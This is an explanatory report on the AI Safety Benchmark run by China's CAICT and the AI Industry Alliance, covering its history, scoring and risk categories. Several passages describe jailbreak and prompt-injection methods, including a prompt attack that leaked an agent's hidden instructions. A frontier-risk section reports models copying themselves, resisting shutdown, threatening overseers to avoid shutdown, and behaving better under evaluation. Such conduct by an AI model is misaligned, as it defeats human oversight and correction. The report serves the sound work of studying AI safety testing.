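# AI safety testing by CAICT and the AI Industry Alliance of China

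## What are CAICT and the AI Industry Alliance, and what do they test?

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院) is a research institute and testing body under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It also serves as the secretariat of the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA, or the Alliance), an industry group. Since April 2024, the two bodies have run the AI Safety Benchmark, a safety test for large AI models. They also assess AI products for companies that want a certificate, and since December 2024 they have collected voluntary safety pledges from Chinese developers.

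CAICT draws attention abroad because several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models, and want to know whom to talk to in China. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 study that searched open sources for Chinese bodies doing similar work to the American and British institutes, listed CAICT among its five most promising candidates and recommended discussing evaluations with it. How closely CAICT resembles those institutes depends on what it tests, which the term "safety benchmark" does not make fully clear.

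### The institute, the ministry and the Alliance

CAICT does much besides testing AI for safety. China Daily (2026) reported in August, citing CAICT, that China's AI industry had probably passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 and that the country had more than 6,600 AI companies. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, CAICT's experts also contribute to policy and legislation, and often publish articles that explain MIIT's view of current issues. The same study dates CAICT's third-party testing of AI systems to 2018. Some test announcements also carry the name of an MIIT "key laboratory" for AI evaluation within CAICT. All the work the study found by this laboratory prominently mentioned CAICT, and the study treats the two as one.

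MIIT's job is to develop industry, and its safety work is part of that job. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*, a report by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, describes the Alliance's meeting in Beijing on 3 February 2026. There, the MIIT official Gan Xiaobin set out four priorities: better chips and industrial models, wider application, international cooperation, and stronger governance through new security tools and industry self-regulation. Given MIIT's role, the tests are likely to include some that help companies sell AI as well as some that reveal its faults.

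The Alliance (中国人工智能产业发展联盟) had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups as of February 2026, according to SESEC, with 337 members joining in 2025. Most members have probably never trained a large model, since in a 2021 count of more than 500 members, most were large companies that do not specialise in AI. The membership figure is therefore almost no help in estimating how many developers submit to safety tests. The Alliance is not independent of the state. A former MIIT vice minister, Wang Jiangping, chairs its strategic committee, and a CAICT vice-head of AI research hosted the opening of the February plenary.

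It is hard to separate CAICT from the Alliance, and CAICT does not always distinguish them in the same way. One chapter of CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a survey of the AI industry in 2025, says CAICT built the AI Safety Benchmark with more than 30 companies, research institutes and universities. A later chapter credits the Alliance with launching it. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes the benchmark as joint work between CAICT and the Alliance's Safety Governance Committee, which is probably the most useful way to think of it.

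In July 2025, Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖) led both bodies, as president of CAICT and secretary-general of the Alliance. He still held the CAICT post on 24 July 2026, when *中国信通院院长余晓晖* (刘 and 淡, 2026) reported his speech at an Asia-Pacific meeting in Chengdu. On 20 September 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, appointed him a vice minister of MIIT, according to the Xinhua news agency's *国务院任免国家工作人员* (新华网, 2026). China National Radio's *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (央广网, 2026) lists the CAICT presidency among his former posts. Neither outlet named a successor or mentioned the Alliance, so it is unclear who now holds either post.

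Newcomers may also confuse these two bodies with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins through dozens of interviews and a survey of Chinese documents. CnAISDA launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI Action Summit as a network of existing institutions, including CAICT, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. As of mid-2025, its main function was to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. It did not test models itself, but some of its members did, including CAICT. The paper adds that the quality and nature of those tests are sometimes unclear. CAICT's results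 should therefore not be read as the findings of a national safety institute.

### What "safety" means here

The titles of all these tests contain the Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*), which covers both safety (roughly, whether a system does harm) and security (whether somebody can attack it). Translators differ in which English word they choose. The rules that China's cybersecurity standards committee wrote for generative AI services appear in English as both "Basic Safety Requirements" and "Basic Security Requirements". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* often writes "safety/security" when translating titles, but elsewhere picks one word, as in "Safety Governance Committee" and "content security". CAICT calls its own test the "AI Safety Benchmark" in English, so "safety" is the natural translation here, except where a source plainly means protection against attackers.

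In the January 2026 survey, CAICT lists the core dimensions of the benchmark as "bottom lines and red lines" (politically sensitive and illegal content), social ethics, and data security. A model can therefore do badly on 安全, which means both "safety" and "security", by giving away personal data, repeating a slur, or producing a political statement that Chinese law forbids. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, CAICT's November 2025 comparison found that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use overlapping methods, but the foreign ones tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while the Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

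A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for judging the answers, so that different models can be given the same test. The full collection of items is usually much larger than any one test. In 2024, for example, the AI Safety Benchmark had 400,000 Chinese-language questions across text, image and video, and its first round used 7,343. By January 2026, CAICT was reporting more than a million items in the collection, plus over 80 attack templates.

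Those templates are for writing prompt attacks, inputs meant to make a model produce what it would normally refuse, many of which are commonly called "jailbreaks". A model that declines a blunt request for something dangerous may comply when the same request is placed inside a story or disguised as a routine step in a longer piece of reasoning. A test made up only of blunt requests would miss this weakness. CAICT cites a February 2025 Duke University study in which an attack on models' visible chains of reasoning brought the refusal rate for harmful requests down to 4%.

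An agent is an AI system that uses software tools, such as a browser or a program that runs code, to carry out a task in many steps. When an agent goes wrong, it can take harmful actions, such as sending a message or deleting a file, rather than only producing bad text as a chatbot would. Attackers can also steal more from an agent. CAICT gives the example of Manus, a Chinese-founded general-purpose agent. In March 2025, a prompt attack made Manus leak its hidden instructions, its tool configuration and data on how it carried out its tasks.

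Frontier risk, finally, means severe risk from the most capable AI: systems that deceive people or escape human control, or that help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. CAICT sets such "frontier risks" (前沿风险) apart from "real-world risks" (现实风险) such as invented facts and leaks, and illustrates them with three experiments:

- A Fudan University team tested 32 models and judged 11 of them able to copy themselves.
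- The research group Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown in a test scenario, used threats to stop it in up to 84% of cases.

Other people ran all three experiments. CAICT clearly knows the literature on frontier risk, but only evidence from its tests can show whether it tests for those risks.

### Three kinds of activity

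CAICT and the Alliance's best-known activity is running benchmark rounds. They recruit models, give them a selection of test items, score the answers and publish the results, sometimes without saying which model got which score. The rounds began in April 2024 with general-purpose language models and later turned to narrower subjects, such as models that write computer code. Benchmark 2.0, a February 2026 revision, added frontier risks and agents to the framework.

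Certificates come from a different process, in which a company registers a product, a platform or one of its internal procedures, and CAICT checks it against a written specification. CAICT has long run many of these assessments under the label "trustworthy AI" (可信AI). In 2021, its laboratory tested 107 products and services from more than 60 companies. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found that two of the three categories tested that year seemed mainly to measure usefulness, such as the quality of machine translation, and concluded that the program had limited relevance to safety. Whether a CAICT certificate has anything to do with harm depends on the specification used.

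The voluntary commitments are companies' own statements of how they intend to behave, not test results, although CAICT handles both. CAICT published a set of Safety Commitments through the Alliance in December 2024, and 22 companies had signed by January 2026. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they had done about risk management, model safety, data security and other areas. The same month, CAICT led the release of an expanded version of the commitments, the Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

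All of these activities are voluntary and separate from the filing that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, requires before a generative AI service opens to the public. Another MIIT body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting partners for its own safety benchmark in mid-2026, according to a South China Morning Post report that BIIA republished. That benchmark has six dimensions and 31 risks.

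### Fangsheng, the capability benchmark

CAICT runs another large benchmark, "Fangsheng" (方升), and English-language accounts sometimes confuse the two. Fangsheng, named after the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history, mostly measures what models can do rather than how safe they are. It grew out of an evaluation platform that CAICT launched in 2022, and is now at version 3.0. CAICT concluded from its data that by December 2025 the overall ability of leading language models had risen 30% in a year, and that the best Chinese models were level with foreign ones in basic skills but clearly behind in reasoning.

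One source of the confusion is *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, which describes the AI Safety Benchmark as a component of Fangsheng that CAICT had originally published separately. There were reasons in 2024 to see the benchmark as part of Fangsheng. CAICT's report on Fangsheng that summer listed support for regulation as one of the system's four purposes, called the latent risks of AI a "sword of Damocles", and cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's worry about AI "taking over" from humanity. However, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* also lists the two as separate initiatives in its own table.

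CAICT's January 2026 survey describes Fangsheng and its results first, then introduces the AI Safety Benchmark with the word 此外 ("in addition") and gives it separate partners, dimensions and a diagram. CAICT says that Fangsheng has already produced an international standard for benchmarking large models, while the survey lists a standard method for safety benchmarking only as a planned project. The survey deserves more weight because it is the later and more direct account, so it is safer to treat Fangsheng and the AI Safety Benchmark as two tests run by one institute. A high Fangsheng score is therefore not evidence that a model is safe.

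### Timeline, April 2024 to September 2026

Benchmark 2.0 normally carries the date 10 February 2026, but the Alliance had already presented it at its plenary a week earlier.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2024 | CAICT publishes the first AI Safety Benchmark results, for eight models | *Chinese AISI Counterparts* |
| 30 July 2024 | CAICT publishes the second-quarter results | *Chinese AISI Counterparts* |
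| 16 August 2024 | CAICT recruits models for a third-quarter round and adds attack methods | *Chinese AISI Counterparts* |
| December 2024 | CAICT publishes the Safety Commitments through the Alliance | CAICT |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA launches in Paris | Singer and colleagues |
| July 2025 | Eighteen companies disclose their safety practices; CAICT leads the release of the Commitments Framework | CAICT |
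| 24 November 2025 | CAICT publishes a 58-page AI safety report and test results for 15 coding models | AI Safety in China |
| January 2026 | CAICT reports a stock of more than a million safety test items | CAICT |
| 3 February 2026 | The Alliance presents AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 in Beijing | SESEC |
| Mid-2026 | Another MIIT institute seeks partners for its own safety benchmark | BIIA |
| 20 September 2026 | The State Council appoints Yu Xiaohui vice minister of MIIT | 新华网 |

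## How is a model tested and scored?

A round of the AI Safety Benchmark has eight steps. CAICT chooses risk categories, assembles test items, wraps some of them in attack templates, and gives them to the models. People or software then judge the responses. CAICT turns those judgments into rates, sometimes turns the rates into a risk level, and publishes the results. Every published number depends on the judging, but CAICT has said almost nothing about how it is done, though it has said a fair amount about the items and the scores.

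The table below shows what is known about each step. "Unknown" means that the detail appears neither in CAICT's January 2026 survey nor in the main English-language accounts of the rounds, though it may appear elsewhere. In April 2024 the Alliance published a Q&A on the benchmark, *AI Safety Benchmark十问十答* ("Ten Questions and Ten Answers"), which *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites for the definitions of the scores.

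| Step | Documented | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose risk categories | The categories used in 2024 | Why a round uses some categories and omits others |
| 2. Write test items | Size of the item bank; number of items in the first round | Who writes and checks the items; how many are near-duplicates |
| 3. Add attacks | Number of templates; some broad types | The full list; the share of items that carry an attack |
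| 4. Query the model | Names of the models in the first round | Settings, number of attempts, presence of filters |
| 5. Judge the responses | The verdicts implied by the 2024 scores | Who or what judges, and how often the judge errs |
| 6. Compute rates | Definitions of the two 2024 scores | Margins of error; weights given to categories |
| 7. Assign a risk level | Names of the four levels in a 2025 test | The cut-offs between levels |
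| 8. Publish | Regular releases, mostly with anonymous scores | CAICT's reasons for the anonymity |

### Categories, items and attacks

Each round uses only some of the framework's categories. The scope seems to change from round to round, so the headline numbers from two rounds may measure quite different things. The first round covered 12 categories, ranging from gender bias to dangerous chemicals, and later rounds had different subjects. The update for the first quarter of 2025, published on 8 May, dealt only with hallucination (facts that a model invents), according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, an issue of the newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates and discusses Chinese writing on AI. Ding took this as a sign that the benchmark was shrinking, but he corrected himself in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* because he had missed a detailed set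 of tests on coding models.

The test items come from a bank built by CAICT and its more than 30 partners. By January 2026, they had assembled over 1 million items and more than 80 attack templates. Some items test whether a model responds safely to an image, and others test whether it draws something it should not from a text description.

A bank of this size is useful mainly because the tester can keep changing the questions. The first round used 7,343 items, under 2% of the 400,000 then in the bank. A million items would be enough for 136 rounds of that size without repeats. But the total is a poor guide to variety, because a tester could also produce a million items by putting 12,500 requests into each of 80 templates, and many of those items would test nearly the same thing. CAICT counts items and templates separately, so it may not have built the bank this way, but it doesn't report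 the number of distinct requests.

It is also unclear who writes the test items. CAICT's clearest description is of its coding test, for which it generated risky samples from fragments of real open-source code and then used prompt attacks to turn them into malicious instructions. It gives no comparable detail for the general bank. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) state that in *LiveSecBench*, a separate safety benchmark for Chinese-language models, a program generates items and people verify them. In its survey of the industry, CAICT notes that good test data costs a lot to label and review, and that automatically generated items still need a human check. It does not say how much of its own safety bank has had one.

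An attack template is a reusable wrapper into which the tester inserts a plain harmful request before sending it to the model. Sending the same request both plain and wrapped shows how much difference the attack makes. CAICT added attack methods in August 2024, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection plants instructions in material the model has to process, such as a document or a web page, so that the model follows the attacker rather than the user. By the last quarter of 2024, CAICT was using attacks on nine multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) and seven language models.

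A second January 2026 report, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* on safety governance, separates attacks that ordinary users can write in everyday language from attacks that engineers find with optimisation algorithms. It advises companies to look for weaknesses that appear only over several turns of conversation or when text and images are combined. This advice is about how companies should test their own models, and the benchmark's 80 templates may not cover all of it. The mix of templates strongly affects the final score, because a model will do well in a round filled with old tricks that every developer has already blocked.

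### Querying the model and judging its responses

The first round included models ranging from 6 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. One was Meta's Llama 2, which anyone can download and run without additional protection. Commercial chatbots usually have filters that block some requests before they reach the model and some responses before they reach the user. Testing the model alone can therefore give very different results from testing the whole product. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs its own safety benchmark. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes the subjects as "systems", which may include guardrails and filters as well as one or more models. It is not clear whether CAICT tests models alone or whole products, or whether it treats every participant the same way.

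The number of attempts matters too, because a model can respond differently each time it gets the same input. If a model has a 5% chance of giving a harmful response to a request, a tester who tries once will probably miss the problem, while one who makes ten independent attempts has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one harmful response. Two laboratories could use identical items and report very different rates because they counted attempts differently.

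Some models may also behave better during tests than in ordinary use. CAICT's governance report cites research in which reasoning models with 32 billion to 671 billion parameters became more careful under evaluation and reverted in real use. It is unclear whether the benchmark's items look enough like ordinary use to avoid this.

The 2024 scores imply that each response was judged to be an accurate and appropriate answer, a refusal, or a failure. The largest gap in the public account of the benchmark is who or what made those judgments. The obvious candidates are human reviewers, another AI model, and a fixed rule such as comparison with an answer key.

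Eight models answering 7,343 questions produce 58,744 responses, which would take human reviewers more than 970 hours to read once at one minute each. CAICT therefore probably automated at least some of the scoring, though the volume of responses does not prove it. Judge models cost much less than human reviewers, but CAICT warns, in a passage about testing in general, that even models built for judging, such as Prometheus, are still biased.

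Answer keys work best when a question has one short correct answer. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by researchers from Alibaba, CAICT and Nanjing University, presents a benchmark of short factual questions about safety, separate from the AI Safety Benchmark. Keys are much harder to write for open-ended responses. It takes judgment to decide whether a story about a chemist reveals too much, or whether a joke offends "public order and morality", one of the 2024 categories. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* points out that institutions linked to the Chinese party-state may define that category differently from their democratic counterparts. Readers need to see the judge's instructions to know what a failure means.

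Even a fairly good judge can distort a low rate of harmful responses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses are harmful. The judge catches 18 of them but also wrongly flags 3% of the 980 harmless responses, or about 29. The reported rate is then 4.7% instead of 2%, and most of the flagged responses are false alarms. Evaluators usually address this by having people check a sample of the judge's verdicts and publishing the error rate. No such figure appears to have been published for the AI Safety Benchmark.

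### From verdicts to rates

CAICT published two scores for each model in the first round:

**Responsibility score** = accurate and appropriate answers ÷ all questions

**Safety score** = (accurate and appropriate answers + refusals) ÷ all questions

Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions, answers 700 well, refuses 200 and fails on 100. Its responsibility score is 70% and its safety score is 90%. The difference between the two scores is the share of questions it refused (20%), and the difference between the safety score and 100% is the share it failed (10%). A model that refused every question would score 100% on safety and 0% on responsibility. This is a good reason to publish both scores, since a useless model could do well on safety alone.

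Three other rates are common in discussions of the later tests. These are their usual definitions, and CAICT may draw the lines slightly differently:

**Harmful-output rate** = inputs that produce a harmful response ÷ all test inputs

**Refusal rate** = harmful requests that the model declines ÷ all harmful requests

**Attack success rate** = attacked inputs that produce a harmful response ÷ all attacked inputs

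The first two need not add up to 100%, even when every input is a harmful request, because a model may neither refuse nor cause harm. For example, it may misunderstand the request, give useless instructions, or change to a safe subject. The 4% refusal rate in the Duke University study that CAICT cites therefore does not mean that models gave harmful help in the other 96% of cases.

CAICT reported in November 2025 that under "inducement attacks" the harmful-output rate of one Chinese reasoning model had risen by 200%, in ChinAI's translation. This means the rate tripled, but the translated finding does not give the starting rate, so readers cannot tell whether it rose from, say, 2% to 6% or from 10% to 30%. A company might accept the first result for a simple shopping assistant but would struggle to defend releasing a model with the second. The starting rate cannot have been more than a third,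 or the tripled rate would exceed 100%.

Sample size matters as well. The standard approximation for the 95% margin of error on a measured rate is:

**Margin** = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of independent items. A measured harmful-output rate of 32.7%, again as an illustration, has a margin of about 6.5 percentage points on 200 items, so the true rate plausibly lies between 26% and 39%. On 5,000 items the margin falls to 1.3 points, which gives a range of 31.4% to 34%. If a second model scored 37%, the larger test would be good evidence that it was worse, but the smaller test would be inconclusive.

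The first round was large enough for its overall scores to be fairly precise. At the same illustrative rate of 32.7%, 7,343 independent items give a margin of error of 1.1 points. Category scores are less precise because the items are split among twelve categories. An average category has 612 items and a margin of 3.7 points, and one with fewer items would have a wider margin.

The margin assumes that the items are independent, and attack templates can easily break that assumption. Suppose the 5,000 items are really 200 requests, each wrapped in 25 templates. If a model always reacts to a request in the same way, whatever the template, the test contains only 200 separate pieces of information and the margin goes back up to 6.5 points. Real models probably fall between this case and full independence, so the number of distinct requests in CAICT's bank would be more useful to know than the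 total number of items. The margin also doesn't cover errors by the judge, which a larger sample cannot fix.

### Risk levels and publication

CAICT sometimes converts its measurements into a risk level. Its July 2025 test of coding models used four levels: controllable, low, medium and high risk. CAICT also offers assessments of a model in a particular setting. These cover hallucination and the actual harm the model could do there, and also produce a risk level.

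The cut-offs between these levels are unknown. It is also unclear whether a level depends on the average rate, the worst category, or how severe the harm would be. Suppose, for illustration, that "high risk" began at a harmful-output rate of 30%. A score of 32.7% on 5,000 items would clearly put a model in that level, but the same score on 200 items could easily come from a "medium" model whose true rate is below 30%.

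The MLCommons benchmark shows how much a grade's meaning depends on its cut-offs. It grades systems from "Poor" to "Excellent" by the percentage of responses that violate its standard, and most grades are relative to a reference built from two small open-weight models. In one set of results published by MLCommons, systems graded "Good" on violent crimes could have anywhere from 22.8% to 68.4% of responses in violation, which few readers would guess from the label. MLCommons publishes these boundaries, but outsiders cannot check whether CAICT's "low risk" is stricter or more lenient than it sounds.

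CAICT updates its safety benchmark regularly. In mid-2025, ChinAI compared three Chinese safety benchmarks and called CAICT's, which had new results every quarter, "the clear standout". SuperCLUE-Safety had last been updated in January 2024, and Flames, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, in December 2023. Details of CAICT's results can take longer to appear. CAICT released results from its tests of coding models in July 2025, but AI Safety in China describes the November report as the first full publication. For 2026, CAICT planned to test registered models in June and July, then issue certificates and publish results.

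Most of the scores were published without the model's name. For instance, CAICT named the eight models in the first round but did not say which score each one received.

### The price of secrecy, and the case for it

The item bank does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Another laboratory that suspected the judge was too lenient, or that a result was a fluke, would have to write its own items. If its results differed, nobody could tell whether the models, the questions or the judges were responsible. CAICT describes a similar problem in its governance report, where it writes that the industry has not agreed on test methods, datasets or metrics, which makes results from different institutions hard to compare. The planned standard for safety benchmarking might help.

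Comparing one round with the next is nearly as difficult. If the average safety score rose from 80% to 90%, the models might have improved, but CAICT might also have chosen easier questions or dropped a difficult category, or a weak participant might have stayed away. CAICT could rule out some of these explanations without publishing any questions, by including the same subset in every round and reporting the scores on it separately.

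Anonymous results hurt customers most directly. A hospital choosing between the eight models in the first round could learn that one had done badly, but not which one. The developer also faces less pressure to fix the problem, and outsiders can't check whether the next version is better.

There is still a strong case for keeping the items closed. In its 2024 evaluation of language models in Chinese, *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测*, the University of Hong Kong's business school warns that exam questions used as benchmarks are easy to find online, so they end up in training data and make models look more capable than they are. In a safety test, a model might learn to refuse the exact wording of a published question but still help with a paraphrase. Some developers may also train on test questions deliberately. Publishing a set of 80 templates with a record of which ones worked would also help attackers.

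CAICT's own reasons for keeping its safety items closed are harder to establish. In its survey, CAICT says that cheating on leaderboards happens and that methods for detecting contaminated training data are immature. It makes both remarks while discussing capability tests and does not give them as reasons for keeping the safety items closed, but they are probably part of the explanation.

Naming the model that failed reveals no test questions, so the risks of leakage and misuse don't justify anonymous scores. MLCommons withholds model names from the results of a Chinese-language demonstration benchmark because, it says, the benchmark is still under development. CAICT could reasonably have given that reason in April 2024, but it is much weaker after two years of testing. A more likely reason is that participation is voluntary. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites several experts who said that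 companies join CAICT's evaluations largely to show customers a good score. A company that feared a bad public score could decline to take part. Anonymity may therefore bring in more models while making the results less useful to people outside the participating companies.

Without revealing any questions, CAICT could also publish the judge's instructions, its error rate against human reviewers, the number of distinct requests in each category, and the cut-offs between risk levels. This would let readers work out what a "medium risk" model had done, and it would not help developers memorise the test.

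## Which risks did the 2024 tests cover?

The first round of the AI Safety Benchmark, published on 10 April 2024, mostly tested whether models would produce offensive, illegal or private material. Its 7,343 questions fell into twelve categories. Three covered bias over ethnicity, religion and gender. Six covered pornography, violence, dangerous chemicals, and the misuse of personal information, company secrets and intellectual property. The last three were psychological pressure, public order and morality, and "anti-human tendencies", which concerns the AI's own apparent attitude to people. The other eleven categories cover harms that people caused long before they had AI.

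Seven of the eight models were Chinese. Five came from companies: Alibaba's Qwen1.5, 360's 360gpt-pro, Zhipu's ChatGLM3, SenseTime's SenseChat-32K and a model from Baichuan. Two came from state-backed research institutes, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (AquilaChat2) and the Shanghai AI Laboratory (InternLM). The eighth was Meta's Llama 2. Five days later, in *First results from CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark*, Ding (2024) wrote for English-speaking readers that CAICT wanted the benchmark to become authoritative, a word CAICT had already used in its headline.

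*Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes the round in some detail but gives no scores. Developers have since replaced all eight models, so the scores would now be of only historical interest. The list of categories is more useful because it shows what CAICT thought was worth testing in early 2024.

A good overall score in this round could have hidden a serious weakness. Suppose the twelve categories had equal numbers of questions, and a model failed every question about dangerous chemicals but no others. Its safety score would be almost 92%. A second model with the same score might have made a few mistakes in every category. Most customers would worry far more about the first model, but they could tell the two apart only from the category scores.

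### The three dimensions

By August 2024, CAICT had grouped the risks into the three dimensions it still used in January 2026. The table compares them with the first round's categories. The matches in the last column are approximate because CAICT's April categories and August subcategories have different names.

| Dimension | Subcategories in August 2024 | Closest first-round categories |
|---|---|---|
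| Bottom lines and red lines (底线红线) | Politically sensitive content; illegal content | Dangerous chemicals; pornographic content; violent content |
| Social ethics | Bias and discrimination; mental health; "AI consciousness"; public order and morality; insults and hatred; physical health | Ethnic, religious and gender bias; psychological pressure; anti-human tendencies; public order and morality |
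| Data security | Personal privacy; corporate confidentiality | Personally identifiable information; corporate confidentiality |

Intellectual property, the twelfth category, has no obvious place in the August list. It could belong under illegal content, or perhaps beside corporate confidentiality.

A few invented examples show how the dimensions differ. A model crosses a "red line" if it explains how to make a bomb or writes a leaflet against the Communist Party's monopoly on power. It fails on social ethics if it advises a manager to reject one of two equally qualified applicants because of her ethnicity. It fails on data security if it gives a private citizen's home address to a stranger who supplies her name.

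CAICT changed the names of the dimensions during 2024, which makes older accounts harder to follow. It had previously called social ethics "science and technology ethics", and the bottom lines and red lines "content security" (内容安全), which can equally be translated as "content safety". In August, CAICT added attack methods that testers can use with questions from any of the three dimensions, so these methods are not a fourth dimension.

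Political content is missing from the first-round list, although it is prominent in the framework. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes the old "content security" dimension as covering "values" (价值观) and illegal activity, so CAICT probably had political questions in mind from the start. It may have left them out of the first round, asked them under another heading such as public order and morality, or asked them and chosen not to publish the category.

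Some other omissions are harder to explain by political caution. None of the twelve categories mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons or manipulation. In November 2023, five months before the first results, CAICT published a paper on governing large models that discussed people using language models to help write code for cyberattacks. SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in 2024, covered all three risks, so Chinese researchers knew how to write such tests at the time.

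### How closely did the tests follow Chinese law?

Most of the first-round categories have a counterpart in official Chinese rules. Six weeks before the results, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document on how providers should check their services. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English. CSET says in its introduction that some of the risks in the document are widely recognised internationally, while others are specific to the censored Chinese internet, such as how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history.

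According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the rules list 31 main risks, headed by violations of "core socialist values", the Party's official list of virtues from patriotism to the rule of law. The rules also require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and CAICT's first round used more than three times that number.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then began turning the document into a national standard. CSET judged that their May 2024 draft, *National Standard of the People's Republic of China* (2024), dealt partly with cybersecurity but was mainly aimed at keeping AI from generating material that the Party dislikes. That material includes criticism of one-party rule as well as hate speech, pornography, libel, bullying and breaches of copyright. The finished version, which CSET translated as *National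 Standard of the People's Republic of China*, has much more detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. CSET doubted that the authorities could enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

CAICT's categories overlap heavily with these rules. Both lists include pornography, CAICT's intellectual property category covers copyright infringement, and hate speech is close to its three kinds of bias. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* adds that the 2024 rules include tests for bias and privacy violations, which CAICT's round also covered. The clearest difference is that the first round had no separate category for criticism of the Party.

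Most of the twelve categories would look ordinary in a foreign benchmark. A developer in California would also want to know whether its model insults religious minorities or gives away telephone numbers. The round was therefore more than a censorship test, and it was reasonable to include Llama 2 for comparison.

Two countries can use the same category and still disagree about which answers are harmful. Suppose a user asks whether the Chinese government treats Uyghur Muslims fairly. A tester could file that question under ethnic bias, religious bias or politically sensitive content. A Chinese judge might fail a model for describing mass detention, while a foreign judge might fail it for denying that it happened. Outsiders can't tell from the category names how many of the 7,343 questions were like this. China Media Project warns more generally that outsiders seeking common ground with China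 on catastrophic risks should not overlook how differently the country views AI. That warning seems to apply to the benchmark too, at least until outsiders can read some of the questions.

The benchmark also went beyond the official rules, as described here, by testing for anti-human tendencies. An early draft of the 2024 rules mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons, but the first draft of the national standard did not.

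### Does the other "AI consciousness" item mean rights or power?

The subcategory that CAICT called "AI consciousness" has two parts. One is 反人类倾向 (*fǎn rénlèi qīngxiàng*), "anti-human inclinations", and its meaning is fairly clear. A model would presumably fail if it said that the world would be better off without people. The other part has appeared in English both as "appeals for rights" and as "appeal for power", which mean quite different things.

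*Chinese AISI Counterparts* gives the Chinese as 权利诉求 (*quánlì sùqiú*) and translates it as "appeals for rights". The ChinAI newsletter translates it as "Appeal for power", and repeats this in a later issue, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT printed 权利, which means "rights" but is easy to confuse with 权力, "power", because both are pronounced *quánlì*.

CAICT's diagram is not conclusive, however, because it contains at least two mistakes. It prints "input security" (输入安全) twice, where one should presumably be "output security" (输出安全). It also has 涉爆, "relating to explosives", where the context calls for 涉暴, "relating to violence", which sounds exactly the same. The same kind of error could easily have put "rights" in place of "power". "Power" would also make sense here, since AI safety researchers often worry about power-seeking, in which a system gathers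 money, computing resources or influence because they would help with almost any goal.

"Rights" is still the better reading. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found at least two Chinese legal articles that use this phrase for the idea that AI systems might ask humans to grant them rights. The second word in the phrase, 诉求, means a demand or petition addressed to somebody else, which suits rights better because an AI seeking power would be more likely to take it than to ask for it. The heading "AI consciousness" also fits rights better, because a claim to rights usually rests on a claim to have experiences or interests, whereas a system could seek power without being conscious. The study cites CAICT's April announcement for the term and lists it again among the August categories. CAICT renamed two of its three dimensions in between but kept this phrase, which is weak evidence that it chose the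 wording deliberately.

So the item probably tests whether a model says that it deserves legal standing or that nobody should delete it without its consent, rather than whether it tries to copy itself or acquire money. The Chinese text does not support the conclusion that CAICT had begun testing for power-seeking in 2024, although the English phrase "appeal for power" suggests it.

CAICT's reason for including the item is less clear. It may have worried that such statements reveal a real aim in the model, or only that users would believe them. A question-and-answer test can measure the risk to users directly, because the harm comes from the statement itself. A hidden aim is much harder to detect this way, because a model can produce a speech about its rights just by imitating science fiction.

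It is also unclear whether CAICT ever scored the item on appeals for rights. The twelve first-round categories include "anti-human tendencies" but not appeals for rights. ChinAI lists both as topics of the April benchmark, so CAICT may have put them in one category or announced the rights item without using it.

### From forbidden subjects to attacks

CAICT's August 2024 invitation to the third-quarter round divided the tests into "input prompts", which cover the three dimensions, and attack methods. The published framework had previously described mainly the content a model should not produce. With the addition of attack methods, it also covered how difficult it was to make a model produce that content.

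The fourth-quarter round applied this to seven language models and nine multimodal models, including DeepSeek-VL-Chat, an early model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The scores were again anonymous, and ChinAI gives no rates for the round.

Images give attackers more ways to get harmful requests past a model. A model may refuse a typed request for instructions on making a weapon but comply when the user sends a photo of the same request written on paper and types only "please complete this list". A filter that checks only the typed text would miss the request. Testers therefore have to check text and images together, which takes many more test items than checking each separately.

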